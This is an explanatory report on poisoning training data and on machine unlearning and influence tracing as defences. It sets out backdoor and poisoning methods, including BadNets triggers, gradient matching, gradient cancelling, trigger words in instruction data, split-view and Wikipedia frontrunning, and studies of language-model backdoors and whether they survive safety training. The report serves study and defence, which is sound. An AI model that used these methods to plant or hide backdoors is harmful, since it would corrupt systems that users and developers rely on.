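# Machine unlearning as a defence against training-data poisoning

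## What poisoning and unlearning are

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that chosen training examples no longer affect it. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) introduced the idea so that people could withdraw their personal data, and proposed that it could also repair poisoned models. Repair is harder because the attacker won't reveal which examples are poisoned, whereas a person who wants their data deleted can identify it.

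### How a few examples can change a model

A model such as an image classifier or a chatbot is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set during training. The training program feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. The final parameters are the sum of all these shifts, and they contain no record of which example caused which shift.

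A handful of bad examples among millions is often enough to corrupt a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The same 250 poisoned documents compromised all the models to a similar degree, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A likely reason is that clean data corrects what a model learns from poisoned data only when the two are related. If a strange phrase appears only in the attacker's documents, everything the model learns about the phrase comes from the attacker, and more ordinary text does little to change that.

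### What attackers want, and how to measure whether they got it

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word or phrase chosen by the attacker. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, used a textbook case. In the bottom-right corner of some training images, they turned 0.3% of each image's pixels white (about three pixels in a 32-by-32 image), then relabelled those images as class zero. A model trained on the resulting dataset classifies ordinary images normally but tends to put any image with the white pixels into class zero. In text, the trigger can be an everyday word. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, used "Disney" in film reviews.

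Targeted poisoning makes the model err on particular inputs, with no trigger needed. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a face-recognition system that misidentifies one person, even in an ordinary photograph. The paper classes backdoors as a special kind of targeted attack, though usage in the field varies. Distinguishing the two matters in practice because a defender who searches for a trigger will find none in a case like the face-recognition example.

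Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's accuracy overall. Cao and Yang describe an attack on a spam filter that learned partly from a spam trap, an address that exists only to collect junk mail. The attackers sent the trap emails full of words that also occur in legitimate mail, and the filter then marked 60% of legitimate mail as spam. The US standards institute NIST calls this availability poisoning, because the victim loses the use of the model.

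Researchers judge attacks and defences by two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For the white specks, a tester would add them to unseen images from other classes and count how many the model labels as class zero. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. An effective backdoor keeps both high, so an owner who checks only clean accuracy won't notice it. For indiscriminate poisoning, the drop in clean accuracy measures the damage. When Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned 1,250 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, accuracy was 69.6%, against about 89% for a model retrained without the poisoned images.

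A defence also has to do well on both clean accuracy and attack success rate, since a ruined model also fails to do what the attacker wants. In *MUBox* (2025), a test bench for unlearning methods, one method kept its clean accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled images but lost it when removing 5,000. The target for the attack success rate is not always zero, because even a model trained without poison will sometimes misclassify a speckled picture as class zero, and a defender can't expect to do much better than that.

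### Where unlearning came from

In 2014 the European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten", and by that October Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling. But deleting a record from a database does not change a model that has already trained on it. Cao and Yang wanted the deletion to reach the model as well. They also wanted to restore security software after attackers had fed it crafted data, and to remove noise from recommendations. One colleague kept getting news about the quiz show *Jeopardy!* because a friend had once searched for it on the colleague's laptop. Privacy has since become the main motive, largely because Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies erase their data. Researchers often read the article as covering trained models, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning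 Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is still very much open to debate.

The sure way to remove the influence of some examples from a model is to train a new model without them. Cao and Yang looked for a faster method, which is easiest to see in naive Bayes, a classifier that works by counting. Suppose that *b* training samples are labelled "malicious" and *a* of them contain a certain feature. The classifier then estimates the feature's frequency among malicious samples as *a*/*b*. Forgetting one malicious sample that has the feature means subtracting one from both counts, which gives (*a* − 1)/(*b* − 1). Retraining without that sample would give exactly the same estimate, because it would count the same remaining samples.

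They tested the method on a re-implementation of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript. They poisoned its training data with samples containing five invented features, equal to about a tenth of the training set, and the share of malware it caught fell from 93.1% to 37.8%. Subtracting the crafted samples restored the share to 93.1%. Forgetting a sample took less than a second on average, compared with 26 hours for retraining.

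Unlearning succeeded completely in this case. But Cao and Yang knew every crafted sample because they had made them all, and examples are unusually easy to subtract from a classifier built on counts. In a neural network, each parameter update depends on the earlier ones, so no example has a separate contribution that could be removed afterwards. Exact unlearning deals with this by retraining all or part of the model, so that the resulting model's training never used the unwanted examples. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters with less computation and aims to come close to the same result, usually without proof.

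### Notation

Suppose a mail filter trains on 1,000 emails. An attacker wrote ten of them, and the defender has so far found four of the ten.

| Symbol | Name | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *D* | training set | all 1,000 emails |
| *P* | poisoned subset | the attacker's ten |
| *F* | forget set: the examples whose influence the defender asks to have removed | the four that the defender found |
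| *R* | retain set: *D* without *F* | 996 emails, six of them poisoned |
| α | identified fraction: the share of all poisoned examples that the defender has found | 0.4 |

In symbols, α = |*F* ∩ *P*| / |*P*|. Goel and colleagues assume that the forget set contains only poison, so α = |*F*| / |*P*|. A real defender may also flag some innocent emails, which don't count towards α. The defender also doesn't know α, because only the attacker knows the size of *P*. Researchers can report it only because they plant the poison themselves.

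*A* denotes the training procedure, so *A*(*D*) is the poisoned model and *A*(*R*) is the model retrained without the forget set. The clean reference model is *A*(*D* ∖ *P*), trained on the same data without any of the poison. If the defender has flagged all the poison and nothing else, *R* equals *D* ∖ *P*, and retraining gives the clean reference model. When α is below 1, *R* still contains some poison, and the retrained model learns from it.

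### Matching a model and removing a behaviour

People use the word "unlearning" for two goals. One is to make the model match *A*(*R*), the model that training without the forget set would have produced. The other is to remove the harmful behaviour. Cao and Yang meant the first. They measured what they called completeness, the percentage of test inputs on which the unlearned system and the retrained one give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

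The mail filter shows how the goals differ. Suppose it classifies mail by counting votes. For each word in an incoming email, every training email that contains the word adds one vote for its own label, "spam" or "legitimate". The attacker's trigger is the rare word "zephyr". All ten of the attacker's emails are advertisements that contain the word and are labelled "legitimate". Only two other training emails contain it, both correctly labelled "spam". The vote on "zephyr" is therefore ten to two for "legitimate", and any advertisement that contains the word gets through.

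Now the defender subtracts the four emails in the forget set, and the vote drops to six to two. Retraining on the other 996 emails would also give six to two, so the result matches *A*(*R*) exactly for this word and every other, but the backdoor still works as before.

Suppose instead that the defender leaves the votes alone and adds a rule that blocks all mail containing "zephyr". The attack success rate falls to zero, but the filter matches neither *A*(*R*), which would let such mail through, nor the clean reference model. The attacker's advertisements also contained words like "refinance", and each advertisement still counts as a vote that "refinance" belongs in legitimate mail. If somebody later removes the rule, the backdoor returns.

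Both halves of the example have counterparts in real networks. Goel and colleagues poisoned 1% of a training set and found that retraining without the identified poison did not remove its effect, even when they had identified 80% of it. They called the task of removing the effect of all the corrupted data when only part of it has been identified "corrective unlearning". For the other half, Pawelczyk and colleagues built a poison that causes no visible misbehaviour. They added random noise to a small share of the training inputs and recorded it. The noise hardly affects accuracy, but it leaves a trace in the model. To measure this trace, they took the clean version of each altered input, computed the direction in which a change to that input would raise the model's error fastest, and compared this direction with the recorded noise. The agreement averages zero for a model that was not trained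 on the noise and above zero for one that was. If unlearning has removed the noise's influence, the average should return to zero.

Removing data and preventing an output remain somewhat different goals even when a developer has full knowledge of the data. Bogen and colleagues observe that a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data, retrain from scratch, and still get pictures that resemble Spiderman, because generative models produce things that no single training example contains. Similarly, removing all the poison would in principle not fix an error that the clean data alone would cause.

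A defender against poisoning mostly cares about the model's behaviour, and matching *A*(*R*) is of little use when *R* still contains poison. Matching the clean reference model would be very useful, since it would also cover harmful effects that nobody has thought to test for, but the defender usually cannot build that model. Privacy requests don't raise this difficulty because the forget set is whatever the person asked to have removed. It is complete by definition, so *A*(*R*) is the right standard. Goel and colleagues add that deleting honest personal data typically lowers a model's accuracy somewhat, whereas deleting poison ought to improve it on the inputs that the attack affected.

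### When a defender can act

A defender can act before, during or after training, and each stage has different requirements. Before training, the defender can filter the data by finding and discarding suspect examples. This requires access to the whole training set and a way to tell poisoned examples from merely odd ones, possibly without knowing the attacker's goal. During training, the defender can use robust training methods, which limit how far a few bad examples can change the model. The defender doesn't need to know which examples are bad but must control the training run, and many of these methods assume something about how much of the data is poisoned.

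To repair a model after training, the defender needs access to its parameters. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that defences at this stage typically also rely on a small set of clean examples, which the defender uses to detect a poisoned model or to train the bad behaviour out of it. Unlearning in the strict sense requires a forget set and, for most methods, the retain set too. A company that downloads a model somebody else trained may have the parameters and a few clean examples, but it cannot draw up a forget set without the training data.

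## How attackers poison training data

An attacker with access to training data may change an example's label, its content or both, or write new examples. Attacks differ mainly in which of these changes the attacker can make and whether a person looking through the data would notice them.

### Changing the label

In label flipping, the attacker leaves the examples as they are and changes their labels, for instance by marking spam as legitimate mail. Each flipped example shifts the model's parameters the wrong way. Random flips do little harm because the correct examples outweigh them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, note that neural networks tolerate a great deal of random label noise, but a tiny amount of deliberately chosen noise can cause particular mistakes. An attacker who can flip only a few labels therefore does better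 to concentrate them, say on the training pictures that most resemble the one they want the model to misclassify. However, a flipped label is visibly wrong, so anyone who checks the data can find it.

A backdoor usually combines a wrong label with a small change to the input. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the standard demonstration on images of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom-right corner, mislabelled the copies and added them to the training set. That corner is dark in every genuine image, so the bright pixel predicts the attacker's label perfectly and is easy for a network to detect. They tested all 90 combinations of true digit and wrong label, such as a 1 labelled as a 5. In every case the network gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of test images with the bright pixel, and its error on images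 without it rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

A backdoored network can be pictured as two networks side by side. One reads the digit, and the other detects the trigger and overrides the answer. An attacker usually can't add a second network, but training can build both functions into the same parameters. Gu and colleagues found that some filters in the digit classifier's first layer, which detect small local patterns, had become trigger detectors.

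They also attacked a detector of US road signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned detectors misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on ordinary signs fell by no more than three percentage points. They then stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

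In another test, they retrained the last layers of a poisoned US network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded the network might do. The retrained network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the sticker. An unpoisoned network lost only about 2.5 points with the sticker. The retraining had not changed the poisoned network's early layers, which still detected the sticker.

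*BadNets* assumes a stronger attacker than most poisoning research does. The victim has outsourced the training, so the attacker controls the training run as well as the data, and Gu and colleagues adjusted the training settings when a run failed to converge. They also used a lot of poison, reporting success in the digit experiments with backdoored images making up "only 10%" of the training set. An attacker who can only slip a few files into a dataset has neither advantage, though Goel and colleagues' white specks work on the same principle as the *BadNets* backdoors.

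### Keeping the label correct

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) presents a targeted attack designed for a victim who checks every label. In its hypothetical example, an attacker wants a security system that classifies pictures of luggage to pass one particular bag as safe. The attacker can alter a small part of the training set, usually less than 1%, but a human inspects all of it, so each altered picture must still look normal and match its label.

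Without the inspector, the attacker could insert a picture of the bag with the label "safe". Training would then compute the gradient for this example, a list of numbers giving, for each parameter, how fast the error would rise if that parameter increased. It would move the parameters in the opposite direction, and the model would learn to classify the bag as safe. Gradient matching produces nearly the same movement without the mislabelled picture. The attacker takes pictures of bags that really are safe and changes their pixels slightly, until their combined gradient points in the same direction as the mislabelled picture's gradient.

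In symbols, let θ be the model's parameters and ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*) its error on input *x* with label *y*. The target picture is *x*ₜ, and the attacker wants the model to give it the label *y*′. Each poisoned picture *x*ᵢ keeps its correct label *y*ᵢ and receives a small alteration δᵢ. The two gradients are

*g*ₜ = ∇ ℓ(θ; *x*ₜ, *y*′)

*g*ₚ = Σ ∇ ℓ(θ; *x*ᵢ + δᵢ, *y*ᵢ), summed over the poisoned pictures,

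where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ. The attacker chooses the alterations that minimise

*B* = 1 − (*g*ₜ · *g*ₚ) / (‖*g*ₜ‖ ‖*g*ₚ‖),

while changing no pixel by more than a limit ε. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. *B* is therefore 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because the lengths of gradients vary enormously in the course of training.

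To see why this works, suppose a training step moves the parameters by −η*g*, where η is the step size and *g* is the gradient on the whole training set. The error on the pair (*x*ₜ, *y*′) then changes by roughly −η(*g*ₜ · *g*). If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, this change is negative, so the victim's ordinary training moves the model closer to the attacker's answer. Geiping and colleagues give a theorem along these lines for sufficiently small steps. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed, because the clean data also contribute to *g* and may turn it away from *g*ₜ.

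The attacker must also compute the alterations in advance, on a clean model with one fixed set of parameters. The victim will start from different random parameters and will probably shift, crop and flip the pictures during training. Geiping and colleagues therefore applied random shifts, crops and flips while optimising the poison, restarted several times and kept the best result. The evidence that such poison survives a real training run is experimental. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they compromised a standard network by altering 0.1% of the training pictures, changing no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels. In one example, altered pictures of Labradors made a newly trained network classify a particular picture of an otter as a dog.

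The computation took about as long as one pass through the training data, compared with an estimated equivalent of nearly 9,000 passes for an earlier method. But in the basic version, the attacker has to know the design of the victim's network and choose the target beforehand. Ordinary tests show nothing wrong until the model processes the target picture.

### Making a bad model the place where training stops

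Gradient cancelling, an indiscriminate attack that Lu and colleagues introduced in 2023, works from the end of training backwards. As Pawelczyk and colleagues describe it, the attacker first finds a set of parameters that performs badly, θ_low. The attacker then alters some training examples so that, at θ_low, the gradients of the clean and the poisoned examples add up to zero:

Σ_clean ∇ ℓ(θ_low; *x*, *y*) + Σ_poisoned ∇ ℓ(θ_low; *x* + δ, *y*) = 0.

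Training moves the parameters only as long as there is a gradient to follow, so a run that reaches θ_low stays there.

Suppose a model is a single number, θ, trained to minimise the sum of half the squared distances to 99 data points that all equal 0. Training on this clean data gives θ = 0, but the attacker wants θ = 1. At θ = 1, each clean point contributes a gradient of 1 − 0 = 1, for a total of 99. One poisoned point at 100 contributes 1 − 100 = −99, which brings the sum to zero, so training settles at θ = 1. If the victim discards every value above 10, each poisoned point can offset at most 9, and the attacker needs eleven. Similarly, limits on how far an attacker can alter an image raise the number of poisoned images needed.

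In this example θ = 1 is the only resting point, so training must end there. A neural network has many resting points, so training can stop at θ_low, where the gradient is zero, but may end elsewhere. Partial success still does a lot of damage, as it did when Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned a CIFAR-10 classifier this way.

### Poisoning a language model's instruction data

A language model first learns to continue text from an enormous corpus, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset. In instruction tuning, a common form of fine-tuning, the dataset consists of requests paired with good answers. A fine-tuning dataset may contain only thousands of examples, some from outside contractors or public collections, so a small contribution has more influence than it would in pretraining.

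Wan and colleagues attacked this stage in 2023. The attacker picks an everyday word or name as the trigger, finds training examples that already contain it and changes their answers. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' version with film reviews, each training text consists of a review, the words "The sentiment is:" and the correct answer. The attacker alters the answer only where the review mentions Disney. The model learns to give the attacker's answer for reviews that mention Disney and to judge other reviews by their content. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Wan and colleagues needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make the language model T5 treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative. Because the name occurs naturally, the trigger is hard to spot and users will set off the backdoor without the attacker's help.

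A kind of task can also act as a trigger, just as a word can. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned instruction tuning, used poison that makes a model mention a chosen name when it does one kind of task. The name appeared in an average of only 0.47% of answers to other tasks, so a test on those tasks would probably miss the poison. Among models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, larger ones were not consistently more or less vulnerable.

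### Getting poison into web-scale data

All these attacks assume that the attacker's examples end up in the training set. Carlini and colleagues showed two ways to ensure this for datasets taken from the web.

Carlini and colleagues named one attack split-view poisoning. Large image datasets are often just lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the pictures would be expensive and might infringe copyright or privacy. Each user downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after the list was compiled. Meanwhile, some of the domain names expire, and anyone can buy them. The new owner can change the picture at the listed address, but the caption in the dataset stays the same. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images.

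The researchers bought some expired domains and logged requests for images without serving any. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test the effect without harming anyone, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify the chosen image in 60% of cases. When the aim was to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

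In the other attack, frontrunning, an attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot is taken. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots, which permanently keep any edit that is live when the article is copied. English Wikipedia took its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in a fixed order. Using earlier snapshots, Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when a given article would be copied to within about half an hour. Since roughly a third of reversions took more than an hour, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of articles. They did not test this with real edits, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

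Dataset maintainers can stop split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Six of the datasets adopted such hashes after Carlini and colleagues alerted their maintainers. But a picture that its owner has only resized also fails the check. When the researchers checked a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. For Wikipedia, they proposed saving the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until trusted editors have had time to correct it. Neither remedy works for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many language models train on. It has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor to undo a change, so an attacker can publish pages and wait for the crawler to collect them.

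### How many documents a backdoor needs

Before 2025, researchers usually measured the attacker's effort as a percentage of the training data. By that measure large models looked fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their data is an impractical amount of text to plant. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

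A successfully poisoned model writes normally until it encounters a trigger phrase, then produces gibberish. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and regarded an increase of 50 after the trigger as a clear success. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

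The same pattern held for other behaviours, though the tests were less complete. The researchers continued training a partly trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples they needed.

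The pretraining experiments planted only backdoors that made the model produce gibberish or switch language, partly because these effects are easy to measure. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers becomes visible only after safety training, because a model fresh from pretraining will continue a harmful text even without the trigger. The evidence about harmful behaviour therefore comes from fine-tuning, where the attacker needs access to a much smaller and usually better-guarded dataset. More complex behaviour, such as getting an AI agent to take a malicious action in a certain situation, may need more examples. The study also tested no models above 13 billion parameters, so the figure of 250 documents is an extrapolation for the much larger models that companies deploy.

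When an attacker instead wants to lower a model's overall quality, the share of poisoned data does matter. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a controlled fraction ε of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, *C*ε^*a*, with a non-integer exponent *a*.

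This surprised them, because a simple argument gives *a* = 2. A little poison moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The error curve is shaped like a bowl near its lowest point, so the damage grows with the square of that distance. Cutting the poison to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth. With an exponent of 0.5, to take an arbitrary value, the same reduction in poison would cut the damage only to about a third.

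To explain the discrepancy, Halder and colleagues solved a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of such examples reduces the effect of the poison but also loses information. The best compromise depends on the amount of poison, and this produces fractional exponents. The researchers hypothesise that stopping training after a finite time acts as a similar limit in language models.

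### Whether the poison survives later training

The further training that developers give a language model after pretraining may weaken or remove a backdoor. In the experiments with the German backdoor, the success rate declined slowly as the researchers continued pretraining on clean text. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they made only three such comparisons and drew no rule from them.

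Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* simulates safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples reduced the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 reduced it to nearly zero on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But the researchers knew what the backdoor did and chose examples that opposed it. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted would have to rely on general safety training, which might not cover it.

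The same paper summarises earlier studies, which had mixed results on whether backdoors survive later training. Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Backdoors that produce gibberish survived the usual later training, while those that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found backdoors more persistent in larger models, particularly those that reasoned in hidden text before answering, but had inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning. None of these studies put a large model through poisoned pretraining followed by the full safety training of a commercial product, which is the case that matters most to developers.

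### Who poisons data in practice

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They searched two image datasets for domains that had new owners and now served different images. They found only one, whose new owner served advertisements. Since then, several groups have openly tried to poison training data or have left strong signs of trying.

Some artists poison training data to protect their work. Nightshade, a free tool that a team at the University of Chicago released in 2024, slightly alters an image before the artist posts it. An image generator that trains on enough of these images learns to connect a word with the wrong kind of picture. The team demonstrated this effect on models it had trained itself. Outsiders have a much harder time establishing whether altered images have harmed any commercial generator, because companies rarely disclose what they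 train on.

Poison Fountain, a campaign by people who work in the AI industry, aims to stop AI development. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which draws on reporting by The Register, says the campaign asks website operators to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to poisoned data. According to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, the participants think regulation comes too late and see sabotage as the only option left. These reports describe what the campaign hopes to do, and evidence that it works would have to come from a model trained on the data.

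The campaign's premise may also be wrong. The 250-document study inspired it, and The Register's report describes that study as evidence that a few malicious documents can degrade a model's quality. But the models in the study wrote normally unless their input contained the trigger. To make a model worse in general, the campaign would probably have to corrupt a noticeable fraction of the model's training data, as Halder and colleagues did.

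State propaganda is the best-documented case. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, written for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming", refers cautiously to the network's "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat its claims. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, calls the intention almost certain. It also provides firmer evidence about the data, from an audit that found the network's content in the Common Crawl archive and signs that language models had absorbed some of it. Finding the pages in the archive doesn't show how much they changed any model's answers.

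A newer operation has a similar aim. The OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes thousands of fake websites and Wikipedia clones to the Kremlin-linked Social Design Agency, under the name "Project 2026". The entry is an AI-generated summary and does not represent the OECD's official view, so it is weak evidence even for the operation's scale.

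When chatbots repeat planted claims, it is often because they searched the web while composing the answer, not because of their training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found chatbots citing the Pravda network's sites as sources, as one would expect if they had looked the pages up. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline, but it quotes NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, describing the network's strategy as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve.

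*Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, relays a journalist's account of a similar test. The journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and within 24 hours leading chatbots were repeating the claim. That is too fast for the page to have gone through a normal training cycle, so the chatbots had almost certainly found it by searching. Unlearning cannot help here, because the false page never changed the model's parameters.

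## Tracing a fault to the poisoned examples

A defender often learns about poisoning when the model gives a wrong answer. Suppose the *BadNets* road-sign detector, now in use, has just mislabelled a stop sign. Its owner has the photograph and the wrong label, and wants to find the training pictures that caused the error. Because tracing looks for the examples that contributed to one known error, it can find innocent-looking poison that might pass a screening for suspicious examples before training.

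Testing each training example by leaving it out, retraining, and checking whether the error goes away would take a million training runs for a million examples. It would also miss most backdoors, because the other poisoned examples keep the backdoor working when any one is removed.

### Estimating one example's influence

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted influence functions from statistics. An influence function estimates how a model's answer would change if one training example were missing, without retraining the model.

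Let ℓ(θ; *z*) be the model's error on a training example *z*, and suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ with the lowest average error over all *n* examples. At θ̂ the gradient of the average error is zero. Now give *z* a little extra weight, ε. This adds ε∇ℓ(θ̂; *z*) to the gradient, and the parameters must shift by some amount Δ to bring it back to zero. The size of the shift depends on how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. The Hessian, *H*, records this in a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter. A small shift Δ changes the gradient by about *H*Δ, so at the new minimum

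*H*Δ + ε∇ℓ(θ̂; *z*) = 0, which gives Δ = −ε *H*⁻¹∇ℓ(θ̂; *z*).

Each example contributes 1/*n* of the average, so removing *z* means setting ε = −1/*n*. To see what the removal does to the wrong answer, let *z*ₜ be the affected input paired with the wrong label that the model gave it. The error on this pair changes by roughly its own gradient multiplied by the shift:

change in error = (1/*n*) ∇ℓ(θ̂; *z*ₜ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂; *z*).

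If the result is positive, the model would be less likely to give the wrong answer without *z*, so *z* supports that answer and may be poisoned. Koh and Liang's original formula has a minus sign because it describes adding weight to an example. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same convention as this report, in which a positive score means support.

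The estimate can be close, as the earlier model with a single parameter shows. It had 99 data points at 0 and one poisoned point at 100, and training settled at θ = 1. Here *H* is 1 and the poisoned point's gradient is 1 − 100 = −99. The formula therefore predicts that removing the point would shift θ by −99/100, to 0.01, compared with a true value of 0.

Koh and Liang interpret *H*⁻¹ as measuring how strongly the other training points resist the removal. If only the poisoned examples contain a trigger, the clean data offer little resistance, so the poison's influence is high. Without *H*⁻¹, the formula reduces to the dot product of two gradients, which is large when they point the same way. Gradient matching is designed to align them.

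For a network with ten million parameters, *H* would have 100 trillion entries, so Koh and Liang avoid writing it out. Multiplying *H* by a list of numbers takes about as much computation as a gradient, and repeated multiplications give a good approximation of *H*⁻¹∇ℓ(θ̂; *z*ₜ). The defender does this once for each wrong answer and then needs only one gradient and one dot product per training example. Koh and Liang checked the estimates on a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits. They removed each of the 500 most influential examples in turn and retrained, and the actual changes closely matched the predicted ones.

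### Why the estimate is fragile in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the error surface is a single bowl and that training reached the bottom. A deep network's error surface has many low points, and training often stops before reaching one. The surface may even curve downwards in some directions, and then a zero gradient no longer identifies a minimum. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports fairly accurate estimates for small, shallow networks but often wrong ones for deep, wide networks such as ResNet-50. Accuracy also varied with the training settings and the test input. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the reason for the fragility still unclear and re-examined such experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023).

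Poisoned examples are also hard to trace because they work as a group. In the version of the one-parameter model where the victim discards values above 10, the attacker needs eleven poisoned points. The formula estimates a shift of only 0.08 for each, and the eleven estimates add up to 0.9 instead of the true 1. The gap can be much larger in a network. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a whole group can move the parameters too far for an estimate based on tiny changes. They added a correction that improved the estimates for linear models.

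### Searching for groups

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) first tried influence functions on a *BadNets* backdoor in CIFAR-10. Fewer than 69% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned (precision), and it flagged fewer than 69% of the poisoned examples (recall). On ImageNet, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. The researchers therefore designed a method that searches for groups of training examples.

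For each training example, the researchers computed the gradient that would push the model towards giving every class equal probability, as if it had learned nothing from that example. Examples that affect the parameters in similar ways have similar gradients, so a standard clustering program can use the gradients to divide the training set in two. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to forget one cluster while keeping the rest, and tested it again on the misclassified input. If the model was at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, they ruled that cluster out. They repeated this on the remaining examples until they could rule out no more.

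In the CIFAR-10 test, the model's error on the attacker's answer was 0.09. Making the model forget a clean cluster reduced this error to 0.02, while making it forget a poisoned one raised it to 6.91. Across six attacks, including Witches' Brew, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. On one graphics processor, search times ranged from two minutes for a tiny set of face pictures to three and a half hours for a set of 2.6 million.

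The method also helps to tell whether poison caused the error. An ordinary mistake, or one caused by a manipulated input to a clean model, tends to depend on the training data as a whole, so forgetting either cluster affects it. If the first round rules out neither cluster, the search stops. Shan and colleagues tested hundreds of errors that poison had not caused and got no false alarms.

However, these results came from favourable conditions. In the image backdoor tests, 10% of the training data was poisoned. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) later reported that the method performed worse when the training data was unbalanced.

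### Comparing influence before and after a change

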